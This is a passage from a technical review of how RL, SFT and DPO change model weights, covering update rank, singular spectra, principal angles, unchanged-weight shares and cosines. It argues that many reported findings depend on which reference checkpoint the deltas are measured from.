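| Model and benchmark | Before RL | Full module update | Four strongest directions | All other directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ManiSkill | 42.2 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 53.8 |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 42.8 | 69.6 | 66.6 | 22.6 |
| π0.5, CALVIN | 61.8 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 48.7 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-Object | 62.4 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 65.2 |
| GR00T N1.6, LIBERO-Spatial | 75.6 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 81.2 |

For π0.5, this test gives stronger evidence of low functional rank than the one on language models, because it keeps the directions at their trained strength and also tests the model without them. The result for GR00T N1.6, in the last row, is less clear, because the weaker directions alone kept more than half of the gain and so can't all be noise.

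The precision explanation lacks a controlled test. Oh and colleagues trained their own GR00T models for the rank measurements because the official checkpoints had a floating-point mismatch. In those runs, three or four directions per matrix accounted for 95% of the squared norm in the two main types of module. But the runs lasted only 5 to 25 steps, and such short training might produce a low-rank update at any precision.

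The low rank in π0.5 was mainly due to RL using only a few points in the denoising process, not to RL itself. The affected modules receive only the current point as input, and a layer that receives only five different inputs has a gradient of rank five at most. When Oh and colleagues restricted imitation training to the same points, its updates were also low-rank. The attention and feed-forward matrices, which also make up most of a language model, had high-rank updates under both kinds of training.

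### The spectrum of RL updates

In May 2026, Ye and colleagues examined the singular values of RL updates in language models. In almost all linear layers, they found one large value followed by a short, steep drop and a long, nearly linear decline. The effective rank was substantial. The spectra fit both earlier findings, since the first direction stands out but the others together hold almost all of the squared norm.

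Random noise produces a curve similar to the even decline in the update's singular values, so the shape of the spectrum can't show whether the weaker directions come from learning, noisy gradients or rounding. In a large square matrix of independent random numbers, the singular value a quarter of the way down the list is about 64% of the largest, falling to 40% halfway down and 20% three quarters of the way down. Adding a strong direction to such a matrix would give a large first value followed by a nearly linear decline. The even decline therefore isn't enough to support Ye and colleagues' inference that training creates the weaker directions systematically.

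Their explanation for the strong first direction has a similar weakness. They support it by noting that each token contributes a rank-1 matrix to the gradient. But this is also true in SFT, and a sum of many different rank-1 matrices can have full rank.

Behavioural tests are more informative. Ye and colleagues evaluated rank-1 versions of RL models on tasks outside maths, and most scores fell. For a 32B Qwen2.5 model trained with DAPO, instruction following dropped from 53.4 to 46.7, general knowledge on MMLU from 86.5 to 83.4, and safety knowledge from 86.6 to 82.2. They conclude that the weaker directions preserve these abilities.

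The rescaling is another possible explanation for the loss. The rank-1 version of Qwen2.5-7B-R1 scored 71.2 on MMLU, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, presumably its starting model, scored 74.6. Removing the entire update would have restored the starting model's score, so the loss can't come only from missing directions. The amplified first direction must have done some harm, perhaps because the weaker directions normally offset its side effects. Testing the first direction at its trained strength would help separate the effect of rescaling from that of the missing directions.

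Ye and colleagues also reduced the update to rank 1 every ten steps during GRPO training. Reward on training problems was lower than in ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on test problems was only slightly lower. This suggests that the weaker directions help the model more on its training problems than on new ones. However, safety scores fell clearly. The ten steps of ordinary training after each reduction could also have built up the weaker directions again.

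### Principal angles and singular-value change

The singular directions of the delta show how training moved a matrix. Zhu and colleagues instead compared the singular directions of the weight matrix itself before and after training. They report that RLVR rotated the principal directions less than SFT did and changed the singular values less. They conclude that RLVR learns outside the principal directions, while SFT targets them.

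RL's smaller rotation and singular-value change could simply reflect smaller updates. Relative displacement limits the change in singular values, and SFT moved Olmo 3's weights at least a hundred times as far as RL-Zero did. Principal angles also tend to shrink with the size of the update, at least when the singular values are well separated. To compare directions fairly, one could scale the SFT delta down to the size of the RL delta before measuring the rotation each produces.

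Zhu and colleagues have other evidence that depends less on size. When they let RL change only the principal weights, the entries that are largest in a low-rank version of the matrix, performance dropped markedly. They also tried PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts training in the strongest singular directions of the reference matrix. It had no obvious advantage over ordinary LoRA in RL, and forcing updates into those directions often made training collapse. Some of these failures may come from the high learning rates used to force the updates, but the results still suggest that RL works poorly when confined to the principal directions.

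### The useful part of the update in the base's singular space

Zhang and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (July 2026), reporting that the part of an RL update that improves reasoning lies largely within the base model's singular space. Their method projects a finished update onto that space and discards the rest, without further training. The remaining core can be as small as about 0.58% of the model's parameters, and it preserved more than 99% of the performance after RL. It also improved maths results when the model had many attempts at each problem.

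The singular directions of a full-rank square matrix together span the whole space, so the projection removes something only if it uses some of them, presumably the strongest. If the columns of *Uₖ* and *Vₖ* are the *k* chosen output and input directions, the core of the update is

$$\Delta_{\text{core}} = U_k M V_k^{\top}, \qquad M = U_k^{\top} \Delta V_k.$$

The small matrix *M* describes how the update maps the chosen input directions to the chosen output directions. If *M* has 0.58% as many entries as a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, *k* is about 310.

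An update of this form can be consistent with Zhu's measurements, because it changes the connections inside the leading subspace without rotating the subspace. A small example shows this:

$$W_{\text{ref}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.01 & 0 \\ 0.01 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The update lies entirely within the two leading singular directions of the reference matrix, with a relative displacement of 0.6%. Yet both principal angles between the top *k* = 2 singular subspaces before and after the update are zero, and the singular values change by only 0.006% of their norm. For *k* = 1, the angle is about 0.6 degrees. Small angles and a stable spectrum therefore don't prove that an update avoids the leading directions.

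The two studies also describe different parts of the update, since Zhu and colleagues mapped all the visible changes, while Zhang and colleagues looked for the part that improves performance. Most of an update could lie outside the leading directions even if the small part inside them produced the gain. Rounding adds to the difference because it hides many changes to principal weights.

Zhu and colleagues attribute RLVR's gains to learning outside the principal directions, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat much of what lies outside the core they identify as interference. Testing both parts of the same delta separately, with and without rescaling, would address this disagreement directly.

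### The starting checkpoints

The principal directions come from the reference checkpoint, so an update's overlap with them depends on which checkpoint is the reference. Suppose SFT rotates a matrix's strongest output direction by 30 degrees, and RL then changes the weights only along the output direction perpendicular to the new one, in the plane of that rotation. None of the RL update lies along the SFT model's strongest direction, but a quarter of its squared norm lies along the base model's.

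The studies differ in which checkpoints they start from.

| Study | Main measure | Reference checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Exact rank | Three SFT models and one instruct model |
| Cai and colleagues | Rank-1 replacement | Mostly pretrained bases, also a distilled Qwen model and a Llama model after SFT |
| Ye and colleagues | Spectra, rank-1 replacement | Instruct models in their own RL runs, various starting points for released models |
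| Oh and colleagues | Effective rank | SFT models for RL, mostly base models for imitation |
| Zhu and colleagues | Principal angles, singular-value change | A collection with base, SFT and distilled references |
| Zhang and colleagues | Projection onto singular space | What they call "the base model" |

Mukherjee and colleagues measured rank only for training that followed SFT or instruction tuning, while most of the replacement tests by Cai and colleagues cover RL applied directly to a base model. Rounding and the different definitions of rank are enough to reconcile their results, but nobody has applied both measures to the same pairs of checkpoints.

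Some deltas also span more than one kind of training. Cai and colleagues measure the delta of their on-policy distillation model from Qwen3-8B-Base, but the model's name refers to the OpenThoughts dataset, so the delta may include an earlier SFT stage. Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 is a clearer case. Ye and colleagues measured its delta from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and its developer had applied SFT, then GRPO, then SFT again. Reducing this update to rank 1 raised the safety score from 45.2 to 66.1 and MMLU from 61.5 to 67.8, whereas both scores fell for every other model they tested. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT stages, so the strongest direction of this delta can't be treated as a product of RL alone.

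## What a change of reference does to each measure

Moving the reference checkpoint back adds whole stages of training to the delta. For a model that went from a base through SFT to RL,

$$\theta_{\text{RL}} - \theta_{\text{base}} = \underbrace{(\theta_{\text{SFT}} - \theta_{\text{base}})}_{S} + \underbrace{(\theta_{\text{RL}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}})}_{R}.$$

The cumulative delta is exactly the sum of the stage deltas because the SFT weights cancel, and the same holds for any number of stages. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) splits the updates of 12 post-training pipelines in this way. Measures computed from the deltas are generally not additive.

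### Share of unchanged weights

If neither stage changed a weight, it still has its old value at the end. If one stage changed it, the value is different. If both did, it is different unless the second change exactly undid the first. Leaving exact reversals aside, two stages that leave shares *s*₁ and *s*₂ unchanged together leave a share *s* with

$$\max(0,\; s_1 + s_2 - 1) \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min(s_1, s_2).$$

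The upper limit applies when one stage changed every weight that the other changed, and the lower limit when the changes overlap as little as possible. If the two sets of changes are independent, *s* = *s*₁*s*₂.

If SFT leaves 6% of weights unchanged and RL leaves 80% unchanged, the share unchanged by both is between 0 and 6%, or 4.8% if the changes are independent. An RL stage whose changes are sparse relative to the SFT model must therefore appear dense when measured from the base. The true share is probably close to 6%, since some of the weights that SFT leaves unchanged, such as the vocabulary rows of unused tokens, are unlikely to change in RL either.

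Exact reversals could raise the share, but RL changed only 20% of the weights, so the share would be 26% even if every one of those changes restored the base value. A share near 26% is very unlikely because, in Olmo 3, SFT moved a typical weight near 0.02 by about 25 bf16 gaps, while many of the changes in later stages cover a single gap. The limits also hold for the weights whose gradients cancelled out in the PRIME run of Mukherjee and colleagues, because the cancellation happened within one stage and *s*₂ already includes those weights.

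The lower limit is useful when both stages are sparse. Shiromani gives separate shares for DPO and RLVR, and these shares set limits for a delta that spans both stages.

| Stages covered | Unchanged in each | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO and RLVR | 76%, 79% | 55% | 60% | 76% |
| Olmo 3 Think, DPO and RLVR | 79%, 68% | 47% | 54% | 68% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO and RLVR | 67%, 61% | 28% | 41% | 61% |
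| Olmo 3 Think, SFT, DPO and RLVR | 1%, 79%, 68% | 0% | 0.5% | 1% |

Separate runs tend to change the same small weights, so the real shares of unchanged weights are probably higher than estimates that assume independence. Still, a delta over two sparse stages is generally denser than the delta of either stage alone. This matters when studies divide a pipeline differently. Qi and colleagues treat DPO and RL in Olmo 3 Think as one step after SFT, while Shiromani measures them separately, so "the RL update" of this model would have two different shares of unchanged weights.

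Moving the reference further back removes the contrast between training methods. Shiromani finds that 0% of the weights, to two decimal places, are unchanged between the last checkpoint of general pretraining and the Olmo 3 base. The RL-Zero models kept 53% to 72% of the base's weights, but they would also have about 0% unchanged if measured from that earlier checkpoint.

The limits hold when "unchanged" means identical. They can fail when there is a tolerance, because two changes within it may add up to one that exceeds it. Near 0.0015, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.0000076 apart. If each of two stages moves such a weight up by one gap, both changes fall within a tolerance of 0.00001, but their total of 0.000015 does not. The effect could be large in models with many small weights. For math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl, Mukherjee and colleagues report 52.5% of weights unchanged at their smallest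 tolerance and 80.8% at the usual 0.00001. More than a quarter of the model's weights therefore had changes too small to count at the usual tolerance, and a further stage could push many of them over it.

### Size

The squared norm of a cumulative delta is

$$\|S + R\|^2 = \|S\|^2 + \|R\|^2 + 2\,S \cdot R.$$

The last term is twice the inner product of the two deltas, which is negative if the second stage partly undoes the first.

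Shiromani's displacements for Olmo 3 7B show how much the reference can matter. They are about 0.37 from the end of general pretraining to the released base, 0.15 for SFT, and roughly 0.001 for an RL or DPO stage. Suppose the stages are at right angles and all the reference checkpoints have the same norm, which can serve as the unit of length.

| RL model measured from | Squared distance | RL's part of it |
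|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.000001 | 100% |
| Base | 0.022501 | 0.0044% |
| End of general pretraining | 0.159401 | 0.0006% |

This is only an illustration. The 0.37 for the window before the base reflects all of mid-training and the long-context extension, not just annealing.

Treating the norms as equal introduces little error. Shiromani also measured one delta over 43,000 steps of Pythia-1.4B, an older open model. Its displacement is 0.119 when divided by the norm of the starting weights and 0.116 when divided by the norm of the final weights.

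The assumption that the stages are at right angles is more delicate. If the cosine between the SFT and RL deltas is *c*, the last term of the equation is 0.0003*c*, while RL's squared norm is only 0.000001. At a cosine of 0.01, the last term is three times RL's squared norm. At any cosine below about −0.0033, RL brings the model closer to the base, even though it lengthens the path the weights have taken. This could realistically happen, since Qi and colleagues find small negative cosines between parts of the SFT and RL updates in several pipelines. RL's "share" of the distance from the base is therefore not well defined unless the stages are at right angles. The RL model's distance from the base is between 0.149 and 0.151 whatever direction RL took.

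Stretches of pretraining can also partly undo each other. Shiromani reports a displacement of 0.050 over the last 3,814 steps of Olmo 3's general pretraining and 0.065 over the last 7,814. If the earlier 4,000 steps also moved the weights by 0.050, a right angle between the two stretches would give a total of 0.071, and the measured 0.065 suggests a cosine of around −0.15 between them. Adding the two displacements would give 0.100, about 50% more than the measured distance.

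### Direction

Let two RL runs start from the same SFT model and produce deltas *R*₁ and *R*₂ of equal size, both at right angles to *S*. If the cosine between them is *c* when measured from the SFT model, the cosine measured from the base is

$$\frac{(S + R_1)\cdot(S + R_2)}{\|S + R_1\|\,\|S + R_2\|} = \frac{\|S\|^2 + c\,\|R\|^2}{\|S\|^2 + \|R\|^2}.$$

If the SFT update has a norm of 0.15 and each RL update has a norm of 0.001, two unrelated RL runs have a cosine of 0 when measured from the SFT model and about 0.99996 when measured from the base. Two runs that moved in exactly opposite directions would still have a cosine of 0.99991 from the base. Opposite and identical RL updates therefore give cosines from the base that differ by less than 0.0001, so a high cosine between two cumulative deltas may show only that the models share an SFT stage.

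For the same reason, comparing a cumulative delta with one of its parts is uninformative. The cosine between *S* and *S* + *R* is 0.99998 in this example, even though the direction of the RL change is unrelated to that of SFT.

A high cosine is informative if the reference is the checkpoint from which the runs separated. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares LoRA updates to Qwen3-4B made with different training losses. SFT and two variants of it, one that drops wrong answers and one that weights answers by reward, had cosines of 0.967 to 0.977 with each other. DPO had cosines of 0.057 to 0.065 with those three. If the reference were moved back across a shared stage ten times as large as each update and orthogonal to all of them, the cosines would rise to about 0.9997 among the three SFT methods and about 0.991 between DPO and those three. A clear difference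 would then be easy to miss.

Changing the reference can also lower a cosine if it adds a stage to only one of the two deltas. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) compares two RL runs on chess reasoning. One started from an SFT checkpoint and reasoned in words. The other started from a checkpoint that had gone through a curriculum for reasoning without words. The cosine between the two deltas is 0.034 when each is measured from its own starting point. If the curriculum had started from that SFT checkpoint, both deltas could be measured from there. The cosine would then fall to 0.024 if the curriculum's update were as large as the RL update that followed it and orthogonal to both RL updates, even though neither RL run would have changed.

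### Rank and singular directions

Effective rank follows the largest stage because it counts directions by their share of the squared norm. A classical inequality limits how far a later stage can shift the singular values:

$$|\sigma_i(S + R) - \sigma_i(S)| \;\le\; \sigma_1(R) \;\le\; \|R\|.$$

No singular value of the cumulative delta can differ from the corresponding one of the SFT delta by more than RL's strongest singular value.

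In a hypothetical matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the SFT delta looks like random noise and is 150 times as large as the RL delta, which lies entirely in a single direction, the most concentrated form it could have. The effective rank at 95% is 1 when the change is measured from the SFT model and about 2,500 when it is measured from the base, the same as for SFT alone. RL's direction would not stand out among the largest singular values either, because the largest one in the SFT delta is about 4.7 times RL's only nonzero one. RL's singular value is comparable to those about three quarters of the way down the SFT delta's ranking.

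The reverse can also happen. If SFT had changed the matrix in only five directions and RL had added faint noise in all 4,096, the cumulative delta would have an effective rank of at most 5, although its exact rank would still be 4,096. The delta from the RL stage alone would have an effective rank in the thousands.

The choice of reference determines which directions a method based on singular directions uses. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) describes SURGE, a way of combining two checkpoints from one RL run without further training. It keeps the strongest directions of one checkpoint's update and takes the rest from the other. SURGE subtracts the weights at the start of RL from each checkpoint before the decomposition, so the directions describe what RL changed. If it instead subtracted the weights from before a large SFT stage, both updates would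 contain the same SFT delta, which would supply most of the strongest directions.

Qi and colleagues take a different approach and keep the base model's singular directions as a fixed set of coordinates for every stage:

$$P(\Delta) = U_0^{\top} \Delta V_0.$$

*U*₀ and *V*₀ contain the output and input directions of the base matrix. A diagonal entry of *P* strengthens or weakens an existing connection between an input and an output direction, and an off-diagonal entry connects an input direction to a different output direction. Since the coordinates are fixed, *P*(*S* + *R*) = *P*(*S*) + *P*(*R*), so the diagonal and off-diagonal parts of the two stages add up to those of the total update. The split between diagonal and off-diagonal parts still depends on which model supplies the coordinates. Suppose SFT rotated the two strongest input directions and the two strongest output directions of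 a matrix by 30 degrees, each pair within its own plane, and RL then only strengthened the first connection. RL's update would be entirely diagonal in the SFT model's coordinates, but 37.5% of its squared norm would be off-diagonal in the base's coordinates.

### What the stage deltas determine

Anyone who has the full weight deltas from every stage can add them up and recompute most measures exactly for a new reference. The published figures for each stage are usually only enough to work out a range for the new value, because they leave out how the stages' changes overlap.

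| Cumulative measure | With the full stage deltas | With only one figure per stage |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Exact | A range; exact value needs the inner products |
| Relative displacement | Exact, given the reference's norm | A range, given the norms |
| Unchanged share, identical values | Exact | The limits above, apart from reversals |
| Unchanged share, absolute tolerance | Exact | No reliable limits |
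| Unchanged share, relative tolerance | Needs the weights | No reliable limits |
| Cosine between two deltas | Exact | Needs norms and inner products |
| Exact rank | Exact | At most the sum of the stage ranks |
| Effective rank | Exact | Close to the largest stage's, if that stage dominates |
| Principal angles, change in singular values | Needs the weights | At best an upper limit |

A delta computed from fp32 master weights also isn't enough to predict what share of weights is unchanged in the released bf16 files, because rounding depends on the size of each weight.

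A delta's effect on the model's output also depends on the weights it is added to. Shiromani measures this effect with leverage, which is the output change a delta causes divided by the change a random delta of the same size causes at the same reference. The same 43,000-step Pythia delta has 3.5 to 5.6 times as much leverage at the final checkpoint as at the starting one.

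## Measuring from the base or from the SFT model

Eurus-2-7B-PRIME is a maths model trained with SFT and then RL. It averages 44.2 on five maths tests, compared with 35.0 for its SFT model and 35.8 for its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All of the gain came in the RL stage. But SFT moved the weights roughly 24 times as far as RL did, so a delta measured from the base comes almost entirely from SFT, which didn't raise the score.

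These figures come from the 12 pipelines that Qi and colleagues split into stages.

### The size of each stage

The pipelines cover eight model families with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ten of the pipelines have at least one stage after SFT. The table gives each stage's relative displacement from its starting checkpoint. For OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, however, "DPO and RL" gives the displacement over both stages together, measured from the SFT model.

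| Pipeline | Base | SFT | Later stage | Displacement of later stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and two RL models | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.192 | RL | 0.001, 0.005 |
| Klear-Reasoner 8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.290 | RL | 0.002 |
| Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B | 0.038 | DPO | 0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-SFT and -DPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.006 | DPO | 0.0003 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 7B | 0.073 | DPO; DPO and RL | 0.002, 0.002 |
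| Llama 3 8B RLHF | Llama 3 8B | 0.019 | RL | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | DeepSeek-Math base | 0.030 | RL | 0.002 |
| Eurus-2 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.024 | RL | 0.001 |
| MiMo 7B | MiMo base | 0.189 | RL | 0.003 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Olmo 3 base | 0.248 | DPO and RL | 0.002 |

The other two pipelines have no stage after SFT. UniReason has an SFT model and an RL model, trained separately from the same 14B Qwen3 model, and SkyRL-Agent is an 8B Qwen3 model trained directly with RL.

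The norm of the weight change from the later stage is 0.004 to 0.17 times the norm of the whole base-to-final delta. If the changes from the two stages are orthogonal, SFT therefore accounts for 97% to 99.998% of the squared norm.

The 0.17 is apparently for Zephyr, and it may be too high. Shiromani finds a displacement of 0.0014 for the same DPO stage, a fifth of the value in the table. Qi and colleagues count only the seven large matrices in each layer, while Shiromani counts all the weights. That may be why they get 0.248 and 0.150 for Olmo 3's Think SFT stage, but it can hardly explain the fivefold gap for Zephyr. With Shiromani's value, Zephyr's DPO stage would be about 0.04 of the whole, similar to the share in several other pipelines.

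### How to compare two rotations

Qi and colleagues ask whether RL turns the weights the same way as SFT did. For each weight matrix, with *S* for the SFT delta and *R* for the delta of the later stage, they proceed as follows:

1. Write both deltas in the fixed coordinates of the base model's singular directions, as *P*(*S*) and *P*(*R*).
2. Remove the diagonal entries, which only strengthen or weaken existing connections. Call the remaining matrices *P*_S and *P*_R.
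3. Compute the cosine between them.
4. Take the median over all the model's matrices, and compare it with the median that random updates to matrices of the same shapes would give.

$$\cos_{\text{off}} = \frac{\langle P_S, P_R\rangle}{\|P_S\|\,\|P_R\|}$$

They call the off-diagonal part rotation because a small change of this kind turns the singular directions and leaves the singular values almost unchanged. Suppose a base matrix has singular values 2 and 1, SFT turns its two output directions by 10 degrees, and RL turns them back by 2 degrees. The off-diagonal parts are

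$$P_S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.174 \\ 0.347 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.034 \\ -0.069 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their cosine is −1, although RL undid only a fifth of the turn. The cosine gives the direction of RL's rotation relative to SFT's. To find how much of SFT's rotation RL undid, one has to multiply by the ratio of the two norms:

$$\text{share undone} = -\cos_{\text{off}}\,\frac{\|P_R\|}{\|P_S\|}.$$

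### RL after SFT and separate runs from one base

Qi and colleagues compared SFT with a later stage 12 times. Six of the median cosines were significantly negative, three were weakly positive and three were no different from chance. All were below 0.008 in magnitude. RL after SFT is therefore nearly at right angles to SFT, with a slight tendency to oppose it.

The 12 comparisons aren't independent. Two use the same SFT delta of the distilled Qwen model, and the two for OLMo 2 share both the SFT stage and the DPO stage. Three of the 12 later stages are DPO alone and two more combine DPO with RL, so only seven measure the effect of RL directly after SFT.

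The deltas of models trained separately from the same base were better aligned. Cosines between SFT and RL models ranged from 0.009 to 0.146, excluding UniReason, whose reference checkpoint is doubtful. Cosines between pairs of RL models ranged from 0.003 to 0.037, and the only pair of SFT models had a cosine of 0.022. All of these were above chance, but even 0.146 is a weak match, since it means only about 2% of one delta's squared norm lies along the other.

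Qi and colleagues attribute the contrast to the starting point. In their account, RL from an SFT model moves the weights in directions that SFT left unused, whereas two runs from the same base share a bias from the base and the task. This is plausible, because both runs from the base can correct the same errors early on, while in the other case SFT has already corrected many of them before RL begins. However, the paired models often come from different developers, with different data and training lengths, so the starting point isn't the only thing that varies.

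### Whether RL reverses what SFT did

The six negative cosines bear on a claim in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025). According to Qi and colleagues, the paper argues that RL gently realigns singular directions that SFT had rotated, and that these directions matter more than the singular values for performance on unfamiliar kinds of task. Qi and colleagues consider their own results consistent with a partial reversal.

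The measured reversal is tiny. Assuming the most negative cosine is −0.008, RL undid about 0.14% of SFT's rotation in the pipeline with the largest later stage and about 0.006% in Olmo 3. More than 99.99% of the RL update's squared norm would be at right angles to the SFT update. The size of a later stage also limits how much it can reverse. A stage with 1% of the SFT update's norm can undo at most 1% of that update, even if it points in exactly the opposite direction.

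The cosine between *S* and *R* can be slightly negative even if RL undoes nothing that SFT taught. The SFT checkpoint enters both deltas, with a plus sign in *S* and a minus sign in *R*. If the last SFT steps left random noise in the weights and RL replaced it with new noise, the cosine would fall below zero. Weight changes from successive stretches of training with a single objective can have a much more negative cosine, as the estimate of −0.15 within Olmo 3's pretraining suggests.

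Still, Qi and colleagues' measurements don't refute the claim. Their cosine covers all the off-diagonal entries of a matrix, usually millions, so RL could turn back a few important directions without changing it much. If RL does this, the angles between the base's leading singular directions and the RL model's should be smaller than those between the base's and the SFT model's. Reversing only that part of SFT's rotation, without any RL, would then test whether restoring those directions recovers the lost performance.

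### Which part of the update carries the gain

To test what the diagonal part contributes, Qi and colleagues also removed it from each stage's delta and reran the five maths tests. For 24 of the 25 stages that had improved the score by at least one point, the model without the diagonal part scored within 4.3 points of the full model.

Most updates have so little on the diagonal that removing it could hardly do harm. The diagonal holds at most 1.1% of the squared norm in every RL update tested this way. Only two SFT deltas had enough on the diagonal to compare removing it with removing a random part of the same size, and they gave opposite results. For Klear-Reasoner, removing the diagonal lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random part lowered it by 15.2. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the losses were 20.3 and 5.0 points. Without its diagonal part, the distilled model kept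 reconsidering its answers and wrote "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46.

The choice of reference can change the result of such a test. When DeepScaleR's delta is measured from the distilled model, removing its diagonal part doesn't lower the score, which was 54.4 without that part and 51.8 with it. A delta measured from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B would also include the distillation stage, and removing its diagonal would probably cause the same endless reconsidering. A reader could then mistakenly attribute important changes in the strength of existing connections to RL rather than to distillation.

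The rest of the update consists of the rotation and a part outside the base matrix's singular directions. The latter part exists only in matrices that aren't square. This split doesn't distinguish SFT from RL. In Olmo 3, about 26% of the squared norm lies outside those directions after either stage, compared with about 27% for a random update to matrices of the same shapes.

### DPO measured from two references

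Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, describe a similar problem with DPO. A transformer's layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Attention's query and key matrices read from the stream, and the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks write to it. Ruscio and Thompson ask which directions in the stream the updates to these two groups favour.

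For matrices that read, they find the 50 directions in which the inputs to that layer vary most. For matrices that write, they take the 50 directions to which the output head responds most strongly. They then compare the share of an update's squared norm in those directions with the share expected by chance. For a matrix that reads, this is

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\|\Delta\,\Pi\|^2 / \|\Delta\|^2}{k/d},$$

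where Π keeps only the chosen *k* = 50 directions and *d* is the width of the stream. For a matrix that writes, Π goes on the other side of Δ. A value of 1 means chance. At a width of 4,096, a value of 2 means that the 50 directions hold 2.4% of the update instead of 1.2%, so even a clearly enriched update lies mostly elsewhere.

Across 14 comparisons of a base model with a post-trained one, the average was 2.08 for reading matrices and 1.10 for writing matrices. Post-training therefore favours the directions in which a layer's inputs vary most, but only slightly favours those to which the output head responds most.

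For two pipelines, Ruscio and Thompson also subtracted the SFT model from the DPO model, because the difference between the base and DPO models may mainly reflect SFT. The last row for each model gives the stable rank of the output head's update, which is the update's squared norm divided by its largest squared singular value. A low stable rank means a few directions dominate the update.

| Model and measure | Base to SFT | Base to DPO | SFT to DPO |
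|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, reading matrices, input directions | 1.71 | 1.70 | 2.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B, writing matrices, output-head directions | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.29 |
| OLMo 2 7B, stable rank of output head's update | 15.4 | 15.4 | 78.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, reading matrices, input directions | 2.17 | 2.18 | 2.08 |
| Tülu 3 8B, writing matrices, output-head directions | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Tülu 3 8B, stable rank of output head's update | 12.1 | 12.1 | 163.6 |

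The SFT and DPO models are almost indistinguishable on every measure when compared with the base. The DPO stage alone looks quite different from SFT. In OLMo 2, it favours the input directions much more than SFT does, and in both models its change to the output head is spread over many more directions. These differences don't show up in the base-to-DPO column because the DPO change is so small. Based on Qi and colleagues' displacements, DPO adds less than 0.1% to the squared norm of OLMo 2's SFT delta.

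The choice of reference doesn't always affect the result, though. Tülu's reading matrices give nearly the same value for both stages. Two pipelines are too few to tell which result is typical.

The average over 14 comparisons has the same problem and mostly reflects SFT. It counts the base-to-DPO deltas of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 as separate cases, although they nearly repeat the SFT results. It also counts Zephyr as a DPO model, but SFT accounts for about 97% of the squared norm of Zephyr's delta from Mistral 7B, even with the larger of the two published values for DPO.

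Ruscio and Thompson also compared models trained from the same starting point. They gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, a brief SFT warm-up and then trained three copies for 128 steps with the same optimizer and batch size. The reading matrices' enrichment was 3.5 after SFT, 3.7 after DPO and 6.9 after further training on ordinary text. The last value may be inflated because the text came from the corpus they used to find the input directions. The DPO copy improved on its starting point for only about half of the answer pairs, so it didn't learn its task reliably. With those limits in mind, SFT and DPO gave similar enrichment from the same start, so the contrast between the two stages in OLMo 2 may come from their data, length or size rather than from the objective.

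### RL-Zero and RL after SFT

MiMo and Eurus-2 each have one RL model trained directly from the base and another trained after SFT. Their four possible deltas show how much the measures depend on where training started and how much on the reference checkpoint. The table uses Qi and colleagues' measurements, with stable ranks averaged over the weight matrices. The displacements of the full pipelines follow from those of their stages.

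| Delta | MiMo: displacement | Stable rank | Maths score | Eurus-2: displacement | Stable rank | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to RL-Zero | 0.002 | 28.1 | 9.6 → 49.7 | 0.001 | 6.6 | 35.8 → 42.1 |
| Base to SFT | 0.189 | 382.1 | 9.6 → 65.6 | 0.024 | 59.5 | 35.8 → 35.0 |
| SFT to RL | 0.003 | 69.3 | 65.6 → 69.1 | 0.001 | 10.8 | 35.0 → 44.2 |
| Base to RL after SFT | about 0.189 | 382.1 | 9.6 → 69.1 | about 0.024 | 59.5 | 35.8 → 44.2 |

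The delta from the base to RL-Zero measures what RL alone does to a base model, while the delta from SFT to RL measures what RL adds to a model already trained on examples. Both deltas cover only RL, so comparing them is a reasonable way to look for an effect of prior SFT. In both families, the two RL stages moved the weights by similar amounts, but the update after SFT was less concentrated in a few directions. Prior SFT could be the cause, but so could differences in data or in the number of steps.

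The delta from the base to the model trained with both SFT and RL measures the combined change from the two stages. Comparing it with RL-Zero's delta because both use the base as reference would be a mistake. MiMo's full pipeline moved the weights about 95 times as far as RL-Zero did, which a reader might attribute to RL, but the distances moved in the two RL stages differ by a factor of only about 1.5.

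The results for Olmo 3 are similar and cover more RL-Zero models. Shiromani reports displacements for these models of 0.0006 for general chat, 0.0009 for a mix of tasks, 0.0013 for maths, 0.0014 for instruction following and 0.0015 for code. The RLVR stages of the Think and Instruct models, which came after SFT and DPO, moved the weights by 0.0008 and 0.0011. Both values fall within the RL-Zero range, so any effect of prior SFT on the size of the RL update is hard to separate from the effects of the training tasks.

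The two RL changes are similar in size but may differ in direction. The cosine between MiMo's RL-Zero delta and the delta of its later RL stage, each measured from the checkpoint where that run began, would show how closely the directions match.

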